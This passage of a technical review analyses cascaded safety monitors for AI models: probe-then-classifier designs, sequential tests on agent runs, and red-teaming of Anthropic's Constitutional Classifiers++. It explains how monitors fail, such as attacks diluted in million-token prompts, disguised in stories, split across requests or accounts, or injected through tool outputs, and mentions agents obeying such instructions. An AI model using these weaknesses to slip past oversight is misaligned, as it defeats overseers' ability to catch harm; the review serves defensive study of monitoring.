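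McKenzie and colleagues say they would not recommend this rule for a deployed system. Their experiment is good evidence that probes and language models can correct each other, but it does not show how much a monitor on real traffic would save.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) raise two other objections to the median rule in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*. The rule has to rank a whole batch of cases, so it cannot decide about each case as it arrives. It also escalates a fixed share of cases whether or not stage 2 would help. Pona and colleagues trained a second probe to predict what they call the *delegation value*, which is the probability stage 2 gives the correct answer minus the probability stage 1 gives it. This is close to the quantity in Jitkrittum and colleagues' optimal rule.

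Two cases from their tests show the difference. The probe correctly rated a routine report on a wrist scan as low-stakes, while the language model wrongly rated it as high-stakes. The median rule escalated the report, but the new rule did not. In the second case, the probe was confidently wrong about a question on how to damage someone's car. Its score was therefore far from the median, so the median rule kept the question at stage 1. The new rule escalated it, and the language model rated it correctly.

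Pona and colleagues used four of the six datasets, again with equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes cases, and a probe on the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. With Gemma-3-27B as stage 2 and escalations limited to 35 percent, their rule scored 4.0 points higher in AUROC and 2.8 points higher in accuracy than the median rule.

They also tried a stage 2 that was less accurate than the probe. Their rule stopped escalating at about 35 percent of cases even when the budget allowed 80 percent, and it still escalated some cases where the weaker stage 2 helped. These gains came even though the second probe's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the true delegation values for the stronger stage 2.

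Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) had already tried a similar approach in *SafeRoute* with two *guard models*, language models trained to classify text as safe or harmful. Stage 1 was the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, and stage 2 was the 8-billion-parameter version. A small network, the router, used the small model's internal state to predict whether the small model was wrong and the large one right. In one such case, the small model flagged a question about hiding a body in the video game *Hitman* as harmful, and the large one correctly classified it as harmless.

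The team first worked out the *F1 score* that a perfect router would achieve on one dataset. This score combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct.

| | F1 score | Cases sent to the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0.67 | 0% |
| Large model alone | 0.71 | 100% |
| Perfect router | 0.81 | 5.09% |

The perfect router beats the large model by ten points because it also keeps every correct answer that only the small model gives. Nobody can build it, since it would have to run both models and know the correct answer to tell which one is right. The trained router's F1 score at picking which cases to escalate averaged 0.50 over six datasets, compared with 0.35 for escalating whenever the small model was unsure. With the trained router, the cascade roughly matched the large model.

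The router is limited mainly by its lack of information about the large model. When Lee and colleagues gave it the large model's internal state as well, it became more accurate, but the whole system then took longer than running the large model alone.

Another way to choose which cases to escalate is to let evidence build up first, as in sequential testing. *D²-Monitor* (2026) does this for diffusion language models, which write by refining a whole text over many steps. A small probe scores every step, and a larger probe takes over if more than a set number of those scores are uncertain.

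Whatever the rule, its threshold is usually set on a small labelled sample. Pona and colleagues tested how reliable this is on 500 random splits of their data, aiming to keep accuracy at 80 percent or more. When they chose the least costly threshold that met the target on the sample, it missed the target on new data in 43.6 percent of trials. Adding a statistical test reduced the failures to 5.6 percent, but it more than doubled the average escalation rate, from 20.8 to 45.2 percent, and in a third of trials no threshold passed the test. A developer who picks the threshold that looks best on a small sample should therefore expect it to do worse in use.

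### Cascades that beat their own second stage

Kramár and colleagues built their monitor to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained their probes on 3,175 prompts, nearly all of them short, and tested them on several kinds of prompt that were rare or absent in training. The table compares the probe they chose for their cascade with a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash.

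| | Probe | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised in a story missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Flash was much better at recognising attacks that unfold slowly or are hidden in a story. The probe missed fewer of the known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and raised fewer false alarms on legitimate security questions. Because their strengths differ, a cascade can benefit from using both.

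The cascade used the uncertainty band rule. At its best setting, it sent 8 percent of prompts to Flash (about 3 percent, according to the paper's appendix) and had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about 2 percent of the cost. By the cost formula, the cost can be below both escalation rates only if the escalated prompts cost less to read than the average prompt. That is plausible, since some test prompts run to about 900,000 tokens and must account for much of the cost of running Flash on everything.

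The improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving. Flash's error was 2.04 percent and the probe's was 2.64 percent, and the 95 percent error bars of most settings overlap. Kramár and colleagues also drew the cascade's curve by trying different thresholds on the test data, so its lowest point probably looks slightly better than it would on new data.

As the cascade sends more prompts to Flash, the error falls to a minimum and then rises. Past that minimum, Flash adds more weighted error by overturning the probe's correct verdicts than it removes by fixing wrong ones. Replacing Flash with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro in stage 2 gave worse results at every level of cost.

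In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found a similar effect at Anthropic with a cascade whose first stage could only dismiss cases or pass them on. The classifiers were meant to detect requests for information about biological weapons. Stage 2 was a classifier as large as the model it protected, and the stage 1 candidates reused varying amounts of that model's computation. Anthropic keeps the true costs secret, so the team published illustrative ones.

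| Stage 1 | Cost as a share of the protected model | Performance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with a moving average over tokens | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about biological harm | 3% | About the same |
| Copy of the model's last layer, retrained | 4.25% | Close to a separate classifier costing 25% |

The retrained layer is a compromise between a probe and a separate model. It reuses what the earlier layers have computed and adds only one layer of computation. Using either this layer or the moving-average probe as stage 1 reduced computation more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance. Cunningham and colleagues measured performance over false alarm rates from 0.1 to 10 percent, a range much more relevant to monitoring than the whole ROC curve.

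At some settings, the cascade did slightly better than stage 2 alone. The veto rule can remove false alarms, though it can't add detections. Suppose stage 2 alone makes 80 detections and 100 false alarms, and stage 1 removes 1 of those detections and 40 of the false alarms. The developer can then lower stage 2's threshold until the cascade is back to 100 false alarms, and may gain several detections. Cunningham and colleagues give the same explanation, that the two stages' errors are not closely correlated.

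They warn that this advantage may disappear against an attacker who looks for prompts that stage 1 reliably clears. Their test set included 2,500 prompts from professional attackers, but those attackers were targeting a different system. Attackers did directly target Anthropic's later production cascade, Constitutional Classifiers++.

### Attacks buried in long prompts

The clearest example of a failing first stage comes from a comparison of probes in the Gemini work. Kramár and colleagues placed short harmful requests before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code, making prompts of up to a million tokens. The table shows how the results varied with the method each probe used to combine its token scores.

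| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe, attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe, highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Probe, highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
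| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The attention probe missed 10 percent of the short attacks and 88 percent of the long ones. A harmful request of 1,000 tokens makes up about a thousandth of a 900,000-token prompt, so an average over all tokens dilutes it almost completely. The second set of weights is meant to make suspicious tokens count more in the average, but after training on short prompts, the probe still gave them too little weight.

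Taking the highest-scoring tokens avoids the dilution but raises false alarms, because some harmless passage in a long text is likely to score high by chance, just as an agent that takes many steps is likely to trigger a false alarm eventually. A larger version of this probe flagged 82 percent of the long harmless prompts. Averaging over ten neighbouring tokens and then taking the highest average was a good compromise, and Kramár and colleagues used this probe in their cascade. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

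Suppose a developer had tested the attention probe only on short prompts and made it stage 1, with Flash as stage 2. At the probe threshold used in this test, the *veto rule* means the cascade could detect at most 12 percent of the long attacks, although Flash alone detects 94 percent. The retention formula implies that the cascade would retain 6 to 13 percent of Flash's detections. On short attacks it would retain at least 89 percent, so the developer's tests would not have revealed the loss.

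Under the *uncertainty band rule*, a low τ₁ would send long attacks with intermediate probe scores to Flash, which would probably catch them. But dilution can give an attack the same probe score as ordinary code, and lowering τ₁ far enough to escalate that attack would escalate much of the ordinary code too. The upper threshold doesn't help, because these attacks never score that high. The miss rate in the table is for a single threshold, so it does not show how many attacks a lower τ₁ would recover.

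*Averaging* also misses attacks that never reach stage 2, and it can miss some that do. If the probe gives an attack 0.1 and stage 2 gives it 0.85, the average is 0.475, which is below a threshold of 0.5. Using stage 2's score alone would have caught the attack. On long prompts, the attention probe's score contains too little information to be worth averaging in.

A developer who knew about the weakness could send every long prompt to stage 2 regardless of its score. This would work with Flash, though long prompts cost the most to read. It would work much less well with Flash Lite, which itself misses 55 percent of these attacks. Retention measured against Flash Lite would not reveal those misses.

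An agent's record of a day's work can be as long as a million tokens of code, and it can dilute a single harmful command just as easily as the code can dilute a harmful request.

### Comparing the results

The table compares the main cascades. The escalation rates for Cunningham and colleagues are upper limits that follow from a tenfold saving and their illustrative costs.

| Cascade | Stage 1 cost as a share of stage 2 | Cases escalated | Compared with stage 2 alone |
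|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues: probe, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | About 0.0001% | 40% | Same AUROC |
| Kramár and colleagues: probe, then Flash | Under 0.01% | 8% (3% in the appendix) | Lower weighted error, but error bars overlap |
| Cunningham and colleagues: probe, then largest classifier | About 0.1% | Under 10% | No significant loss, sometimes slightly better |
| Cunningham and colleagues: retrained layer, then largest classifier | About 4% | Under 6% | No significant loss, sometimes slightly better |
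| Pona and colleagues: probe, then weaker 1B model | Close to 0% | About 35% | Higher AUROC and accuracy |
| Lee and colleagues: 1B guard model, then 8B | About 12%, judging by size | Varies by dataset | Similar F1 score |

The measures in the last column differ, and none of them is retention, so we can't use the table to rank the cascades. It does show that a good first stage can reduce costs at least tenfold on fixed test sets with little or no loss of average performance. It also lets us check several of the earlier predictions.

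As expected, the compute used by stage 1 limits the saving. The retrained layer uses 4.25 percent as much compute as the largest model even if it escalates nothing, so it can reduce compute at most about 24-fold. By the same reasoning, the two guard models can reduce it at most about eightfold. Cunningham and colleagues found that the moving-average probe was the best first stage for keeping compute below 5 percent of the largest model's.

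The experiments also support the prediction that a cascade beats its second stage alone only when stage 1 is right about some cases that stage 2 gets wrong. The evidence on pairs of similar models is more mixed. The two Llama Guard models come from the same family, yet a perfect router could have gained ten points by choosing between them. In that case, predicting which model would be right was harder than finding two models that disagreed.

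The Gemini results allow a rough test of the prediction that retention falls when attackers disguise what they are doing. For each of the short attacks, Kramár and colleagues had a language model write a story that contained it. If the chosen probe had been the first stage of a veto cascade, with the same threshold it used on its own, retention would have been at least 91 percent on the original attacks and between 46 and 73 percent on the disguised ones. The actual cascade escalates at lower scores, so it should retain more, but the disguise clearly reduced the probe's detection more than Flash's.

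Two other predictions concern how often both stages miss the same harm. To test them, researchers would have to publish how many harmful cases each stage catches alone, how many both catch and how many both miss. Separate miss rates for each stage leave too wide a range of possible values for how often both miss the same case.

### Prompts and agent actions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single prompts or conversations. The tool-use dataset in McKenzie and colleagues' test is the closest to an agent's work, but its labels indicate how much is at stake in a conversation, not whether an action is harmful.

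Gao tested probes on both kinds of data. On the high-stakes conversations, a monitor that combined a probe with word statistics had an AUROC of 0.957. With a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5 percent, it detected 64 percent of the high-stakes cases.

The agent data came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the output of an agent's tools. The probe used the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model just after the agent read such an instruction to predict whether the agent would carry it out. Each case consisted of ten attempts, and any alarm during a harmless attempt counted as a false alarm for that case.

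With false alarms limited to 5 percent, the main probe caught only 2 of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker. Another version that averaged over all tokens had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts but caught none of the 38. Raising the limit to 10 percent let the main probe catch 53 percent, but its actual false alarm rate was 18.7 percent. As the first stage of a cascade, it would have escalated nearly a fifth of the cases with harmless attempts to stage 2 and missed almost half of the harmful ones. A monitor that used only the visible text did about as well.

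This was a small test with one model and one kind of attack, so it does not show that probes fail on agents in general. The excess of false alarms is harder to dismiss, because Gao calculated that chance alone would produce so many less than 0.2 percent of the time. Gao had set the threshold on 100 cases with harmless attempts from other tasks, and the probe's scores on harmless behaviour changed with the tasks, even though the agent's model and the probe stayed the same.

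## Experiments on step-by-step monitoring of agents

In the earlier worked example, Wald's test reached a decision about an agent in less than half the steps that a fixed-length test needed. That example assumed independent steps and known flag rates, and neither holds for real agents. Several teams have tried sequential tests on recorded runs of language models and agents. Most try to detect runs that will end in a wrong answer, because labelled runs are easy to produce when a program can check the answer, as it can for mathematics problems. Their results are good evidence of how suspicion builds up over a run, but much weaker evidence of how well a monitor can detect theft or sabotage.

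### Estimating the likelihood ratio from past runs

E-valuator, the method of Sadhuka and colleagues, works with any *verifier*, a model that scores a run after each step according to how likely it is to succeed. Let p₁ be the probability of seeing the scores so far in a run that ends correctly, and p₀ the probability of seeing them in a run that fails. The evidence against the run after step t is

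M = p₀(scores up to step t) / p₁(scores up to step t).

This is the likelihood ratio from Wald's test, except that it covers the whole sequence of scores at once, so the steps needn't be independent. Nobody knows p₀ or p₁, but the ratio can be estimated without them. Let g be the chance that a run succeeds given its scores so far, and π the share of all runs that succeed. By Bayes' rule,

M = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π).

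Sadhuka and colleagues estimate g by fitting a separate logistic regression for each step to past runs with known outcomes. If 60 percent of runs succeed and the regression gives the current run a 20 percent chance of success, M is 4 × 1.5, or 6.

If the ratio were exact, Ville's inequality would give the alarm threshold. The inequality may not hold for an estimated ratio, so e-valuator bases its threshold on a second batch of past runs. It records the highest value M reached in each successful run, then sets the threshold high enough that few of these peaks exceed it, with a margin for sampling error. Inaccurate ratios make this test miss more failures, but they don't raise its false alarm rate above the limit.

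The margin requires a lot of data. With Sadhuka and colleagues' settings, a false alarm limit of 5 percent needs at least 116 successful runs for the threshold alone, and a limit of 0.1 percent needs about 10,200. With fewer runs, the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm. A company with busy agents could collect that many harmless runs, but it would have more trouble finding enough harmful ones to fit the regressions.

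### What e-valuator gained

Sadhuka and colleagues tested e-valuator on six sets of mathematics and general knowledge questions. They used two agents that call tools and one model, Claude Sonnet 4, that reasons step by step. The verifiers were weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70, but e-valuator still stayed within every false alarm limit. The table shows the results on one set, HotpotQA, with a limit of 40 percent.

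| Rule | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Verifier's score, threshold set from past runs | 36% | 12% |
| Verifier's score, taken at face value | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold based on Ville's inequality | 84% | 41% |

The two rules that use the verifier's score directly differ only in their thresholds. If a developer chose between them at random for each run, with the odds set to flag 31 percent of successful runs, they would flag 55 percent of failing ones. E-valuator's 78 percent is therefore an improvement, not just a different point on the same ROC curve.

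The token savings are less impressive. Sadhuka and colleagues report that stopping unpromising runs with e-valuator kept up to 90 percent of an agent's accuracy with 80 percent of the tokens on one dataset. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy fell from 57 to 49 percent, which is 86 percent of the original, and token use fell to 84 percent. But an agent that skipped a random 16 percent of the problems would use about 84 percent of the tokens and keep about 84 percent of its accuracy. Compared with random skipping, e-valuator kept about two percentage points more of the original accuracy on MATH and ten more on its best dataset. The verifier-based rules did worse than random skipping on MATH, since they needed more than 98 percent of the tokens to reach comparable accuracy.

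At a false alarm limit of 30 percent, E-valuator also stopped failing MATH runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the other rules. Many of its alarms on MATH came right after the first step, so much of the gain can't have come from accumulating evidence over several steps.

### One threshold for the whole run

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a much simpler monitor. It raises an alarm the first time the verifier's safety score falls below a threshold that is the same at every step. They set the threshold by counting how many safe past runs it would flag. With 99 safe runs and a 10 percent limit on false alarms, they choose the most sensitive threshold that flags at most nine runs. This keeps the false alarm rate within the limit on average, and a stricter version does so with high probability.

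They gave this monitor and two versions of e-valuator the same verifier scores.

| Test | Verifier | Detected more bad runs | Raised alarms earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B | A 7-billion-parameter model that scores each step | Close, e-valuator sometimes ahead | Single threshold |
| Conversations with people trying to elicit harmful replies | Llama Guard | E-valuator | Single threshold |
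| FineHarm, harmful replies scored token by token | A small model trained for this task | Single threshold | Single threshold |

On MATH, the single threshold raised alarms about halfway through a run. The e-valuator version that relies on Ville's inequality detected the most errors under strict false alarm limits, but on Mistral's solutions its false alarm rate exceeded the limits of 5 and 10 percent.

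These results are consistent with Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem, which compares tests when both distributions are known. E-valuator has to learn them from labelled runs. It divides those runs between two tasks and fits a regression for every step, though fewer runs reach the later steps, while the simple rule uses all its data to estimate one number.

When one wrong line ruins a calculation, a good verifier will give that line a low score, and this lowest score contains most of the information. The good scores before it only lower the likelihood ratio and delay the alarm. For the same reason, Shewhart charts have an advantage over CUSUM when a change lasts a single step.

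Sadhuka and colleagues, however, found that a single threshold was usually slower than e-valuator. The difference may be due to the verifiers. Their verifier had an AUROC of 0.69 on MATH, so no single score was decisive and combining several helped. Schirmer and colleagues used a different verifier, which seems to have been much better. They also averaged the delay only over the runs that each method detected. A method that catches more difficult runs near the end therefore looks slower, even if it is just as quick on the others.

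Both teams concentrate on limiting false alarms. In the first stage of a cascade, misses matter more. Schirmer and colleagues show that their method can limit misses instead, by choosing the threshold from unsafe past runs. It worked on MATH, at the price of many more false alarms. (Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user could do the same with e-valuator by swapping the two hypotheses.)

The lowest limit on the miss rate that the method can guarantee depends on the number of recorded unsafe runs. With 20 such runs, the limit is 1 in 21, or 4.8 percent, and only if the threshold catches all 20. A limit of 1 percent requires at least 99. The guarantee also requires future unsafe runs to resemble the recorded ones, which nobody can ensure when an adversary chooses them.

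### A free signal and a paid one

Running a verifier after every step takes a lot of compute, so Schirmer and colleagues also tried a signal that takes almost no extra compute. A language model computes a probability for each token as it writes. They used the lowest token probability in each step as the signal, treating a step as suspicious if this value was unusually low. They tested this on Mistral-7B's solutions to the MATH problems. The alternative was the 7-billion-parameter verifier, which is about as large as the model it was checking.

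With false alarms limited to about 30 percent, the verifier detected more than 90 percent of the wrong solutions. The free signal detected around 50 percent.

Suppose a developer built a veto cascade with the free signal as stage 1 and the verifier as stage 2, and kept these thresholds. Stage 1 would send 50 of 100 wrong solutions to the verifier, so the cascade could catch at most 50, while the verifier alone would catch at least 90. If the verifier alone caught exactly 90, retention would be between 44 and 56 percent by the earlier formula.

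The developer wouldn't save much either. If wrong solutions were rare, stage 1 would escalate about 30 percent of cases, for a 3.3-fold saving. Escalating a random 30 percent would save as much and retain 30 percent of detections, so the free signal improves on chance by only 14 to 26 percentage points. But Mistral gets 74 percent of the problems wrong, so stage 1 would escalate about 45 percent of its solutions, for a 2.2-fold saving.

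Token probabilities reflect how sure a model is of what it writes, and a model can be sure even when it is wrong. The agent that deleted its colleagues' branches had misread an instruction, and it may have been sure of every token in the command. Activation probes, which developers train on examples of harm, need almost as little compute, and the one chosen in the Gemini tests caught more than 90 percent of short attacks. The weak result for token probabilities is therefore a reason to distrust uncertainty as a sign of harm, but other first stages that use little compute may still work.

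### Stopping an agent with simple rules

The monitor in *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) doesn't call a language model while the agent is running. It uses simple facts from the agent's log, such as whether a tool reported an error or the agent repeated a command. A search program combined 5,356 such conditions into seven rules that best separated failing runs from successful ones. At each step the monitor fires if any rule applies, and a betting test adds up the evidence. The test can stop an agent from step 50 onward. Among the runs used for learning, the share of steps on which the monitor had fired never exceeded 68 percent after that point in about nine out of ten successful runs, and never fell below 88 percent in about four out of ten failing ones. The test looks for runs in which the share is above the midpoint, 78 percent.

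The team tested it on an 8-billion-parameter coding agent that tried to fix 300 software bugs. They used 180 runs to learn the rules and 120 to evaluate them.

| Evaluation runs | Stopped | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | 29 | 98 | 29.6% |
| Successful | 3 | 22 | 13.6% |

Stopping these runs saved 34.5 percent of the tokens and kept 19 of the agent's 22 successes, or 86 percent. That is a far better trade-off than random skipping, and better than e-valuator's on MATH. The false alarm rate is very uncertain, though, because with only 22 successful runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 35 percent. On the runs used for learning, the false alarm rate was 1 in 34.

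This success wouldn't carry over to detecting rare harm. Of the 32 runs the monitor stopped, 29 were failing, but the agent failed 82 percent of its tasks overall. The monitor was only 2.2 times as likely to stop a failing run as a successful one. If only 1 percent of runs failed, about 2 percent of the runs it stopped would be failing ones. If it were the first stage of a veto cascade, the cascade would catch at most about 30 percent of failing runs.

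### Harmful tasks spread over several requests

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests how well monitors detect harmful tasks in about 6,200 conversations between a user, an agent and its tools. In some, the user splits a harmful task into requests that look innocent individually. In others, a tool's output contains hostile instructions that the agent follows. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, wrote all the agent's messages and was also the monitor in the main results. The table gives detection rates with false alarms limited to 10 percent of harmless conversations.

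| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split-up tasks detected | Hostile instructions detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only | The agent's action | 78% | 82% |
| Whole conversation | The agent's current action | 94% | 99.7% |
| Whole conversation | The intent of the tasks taken together | 96% | Could not meet the limit |

Following the whole conversation clearly helps, but performance also depends on what the monitor judges. One that looked for harmful intent did very well on split-up tasks but barely beat chance on hostile instructions, with an AUROC of 0.52. More history doesn't always help, however. In *StepShield*, a language model located the start of misbehaviour best when it read the five preceding steps, and did slightly worse with the full record.

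To save computation, a developer might use the current-message monitor as stage 1 and a whole-conversation monitor as stage 2. At the thresholds in the table, this veto cascade would keep 77 to 83 percent of the whole-conversation monitor's detections on split-up tasks, and a lower threshold would keep more. But attackers split tasks to keep any single message from looking suspicious, so a stage 1 that reads only single messages is a natural target.

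Pramod and colleagues also checked when each monitor raised its first flag. They counted a flag as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task. In one conversation, for example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and sends them to the attacker at message 68. Even the best monitor's first flag was well timed in only half of the split-up tasks. Nearly all the other first flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves.

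An early flag at least comes before the damage. But if stage 2 checks only the preparatory steps, finds nothing wrong and permanently clears the agent, the cascade will miss the damage that follows. Stage 2 would have to keep monitoring the agent after an early flag, which costs more than the single run assumed in the cost formula.

Statistical tests have the opposite problem with short tasks, which may end before a test can raise an alarm. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) replayed two likelihood-ratio tests on 48 recorded sequences of four agent tasks each. One test raised an alarm in 31 sequences and the other in 25. The remaining sequences ended before the test raised an alarm. In the simpler test, a bad result multiplied the evidence by 10 and the alarm threshold was 20, so no single task could trigger an alarm.

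An attacker can also divide the work among several accounts, so that no single conversation contains the whole task. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for patterns across groups of users. It detects more attacks than monitoring that doesn't look across users, but its advantage shrinks as ordinary traffic grows very large.

### Escalation during a run

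Each monitor described so far runs on its own. The theory of sequential testing suggests using accumulated evidence to decide when to run a stronger monitor. *SafeDream* (2026) does this for conversations in which a user gradually works around a model's safety training. It keeps a CUSUM score over the turns and runs a further check when the score enters a grey zone just below the alarm level.

*StepShield*'s cascade of text patterns and a language model is simpler. It treats each step separately, and the patterns can raise alarms by themselves. The table shows detection results for 108 runs in which the agent misbehaved and 108 in which it did not. A flag is in time if it comes at the step where the misbehaviour begins or within the next three steps.

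| Monitor | Bad runs flagged | Bad runs flagged in time | Good runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns alone | 86% | 20% | 78% |
| Language model on every step | 95% | 85% | 6% |
| Cascade | 76% | 30% | 44% |

The cascade did worse than its second stage on every measure. The language model alone flagged 6 of the good runs and the cascade flagged 48, so the text patterns alone must have raised at least 42 of those alarms. A veto rule would have sent those alarms to the language model, which would have cancelled nearly all of them using somewhat more computation. The patterns also tended to match ordinary code well before the agent did anything wrong, so few of the cascade's flags were in time.

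The size of the loss depends heavily on the test set. On 1,278 other runs, built from the same templates as the patterns, the language model raised more false alarms than the cascade (36 percent against 26 percent). Even on these runs, only 41 percent of the cascade's detections came in time, compared with 59 percent of the language model's.

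## Red-teaming of a production cascade

Unlike recorded attacks, a live attacker can adapt to the monitor, so Anthropic has paid people to try to get past the safeguards on its commercial models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for a cascade that screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for the three systems that led up to it.

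### From one classifier to a probe

The first system follows the design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025). One language model checks the user's prompt and another checks the reply as the guarded model writes it. Both were trained on synthetic examples based on a written list of what is allowed and forbidden. According to Anthropic, the original version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent but added 23.7 percent to computing costs. It also missed some attacks that looked harmless when the prompt or the reply was checked alone.

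The second system closed this gap with a single *exchange classifier*, which read each reply together with its prompt. The classifier was a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a small commercial model, and it ran on every exchange.

The third system was a veto cascade of two exchange classifiers. Stage 2 was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and stage 1 was about a third its size.

In the final system, stage 1 is a linear probe that reads activations from every layer of the guarded model. Stage 2 is again a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 classifier. The final decision uses both scores, which the cascade converts to log-odds and adds with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

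The probe has to score a reply while the model is still writing it, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange usually starts with harmless words, and ordinary training would lead the probe to score those words as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight in training to the passages that the probe already scored highest. They also averaged its scores over 16 neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word couldn't raise an alarm.

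| System | Relative cost | Escalation rate | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | None | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | None | 0.038% |
| Two language-model stages | 27.8 | About 10% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then weighted average | 3.5 | About 5.5% | 0.050% |

The last row comes from a month of *shadow deployment* on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the cascade scored real conversations without affecting what users saw. Out of a million exchanges, the cascade would escalate about 55,000 and refuse 500. If the probe refused everything it escalates, users would see 110 times as many refusals.

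Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87 percent to 0.05 percent, measured against the 0.38 percent that Sharma and colleagues reported. Compared with the version of their system in the table, the drop is about a third. The final system refused more often than the two-stage system, although the figures come from different periods and models. Nobody labelled the traffic, so shadow deployment can't show how many harmful exchanges the cascade missed.

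### Three sources of saving

The cost fell from 150 to 3.5, a 43-fold saving, but staging accounts for only part of it. By the r + e formula, the two language-model stages should cost 0.43 times as much as running stage 2 on everything, a 2.3-fold saving, and stage 1 should account for 77 percent of the cascade's cost. Cunningham and colleagues report the same 77 percent share, but a 5.4-fold saving over the single exchange classifier. The remaining factor of 2.3 must come from a less costly second stage and better engineering.

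Dividing 27.8 by 0.43 gives the cost of running the new stage 2 on everything, about 64 on the table's scale. The final system gives the same answer, since 3.5 divided by 0.055 is also about 64. The total saving then splits into three parts:

| Change | Cost before | Cost after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer classifier and better engineering | 150 | 64 | 2.3 times |
| Small language model as stage 1 | 64 | 27.8 | 2.3 times |
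| Probe in place of the small language model | 27.8 | 3.5 | 7.9 times |

The last two rows show the effect of staging, an 18-fold saving in total. Most of the saving in the third step comes from removing the small language model, which would have cost about 21 even if it had escalated nothing. The lower escalation rate contributes a further factor of 1.8.

Cunningham and colleagues say that the updated second stage alone reduced the cost threefold, which doesn't fit the other figures because it would put that stage's full cost at 50 instead of 64. The full cost could be 50 if escalated exchanges cost about 27 percent more to check than average ones and stage 1 costs 43 percent as much as stage 2 instead of a third. Staging would then have cut the cost by a factor of 1.8 in the two-stage system and 14 in the final one.

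An earlier test on recorded attacks had suggested a much larger saving. A cascade of the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier outperformed the classifier alone at a hundredth of the cost, which implies an escalation rate of about 1 percent. In shadow deployment, the rate was more than five times as high. Anthropic may have set a more cautious threshold, or the probe may have flagged a larger share of real traffic.

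According to Anthropic, the cascade adds roughly 1 percent to the compute needed to serve traffic to Claude Opus 4. This is plausible, since the original system added 23.7 percent, and 3.5 percent of that is 0.8 percent. The share would be larger for a model that needs less compute.

### What the red-teamers found

Participants in the bounty programme received eight questions about weapons and tried to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all of them. Language models graded each answer against a checklist made from an unguarded model's answers. An answer passed if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score, and a strategy counted as a *high-risk vulnerability* if more than five of its eight answers passed. The top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign.

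The systems faced very different numbers of queries, so Cunningham and colleagues compare discoveries per query. This report adds the 95 percent Poisson intervals below. Each gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the observed number of discoveries, assuming discoveries are rare, independent events.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | 95% interval |
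|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two language-model stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Probe, then weighted average | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The final system has the lowest rate, and Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four, but the counts are too small to establish that. If the final system and the single exchange classifier were equally robust, the final system would still compare at least this well 55 percent of the time. Even if the final system were only as robust as the first system, it would compare at least this well with that system 15 percent of the time.

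The data also don't show that staging did no harm. The two-stage system and the single exchange classifier have almost identical rates, but the 95 percent interval for the ratio between them runs from about one sixth to ten, so the cascade could be several times more or less robust than the single classifier. Reliably detecting a twofold difference would take roughly 5.5 million queries against each system, and all four campaigns together had 1.7 million. The true uncertainty is larger than the interval indicates, because discoveries aren't independent when one participant builds on an earlier success.

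Participants in the programme found no attack on the final system that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail, but they had found four on the first system. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would yield about 1.1 such attacks on average, and would yield none about a third of the time.

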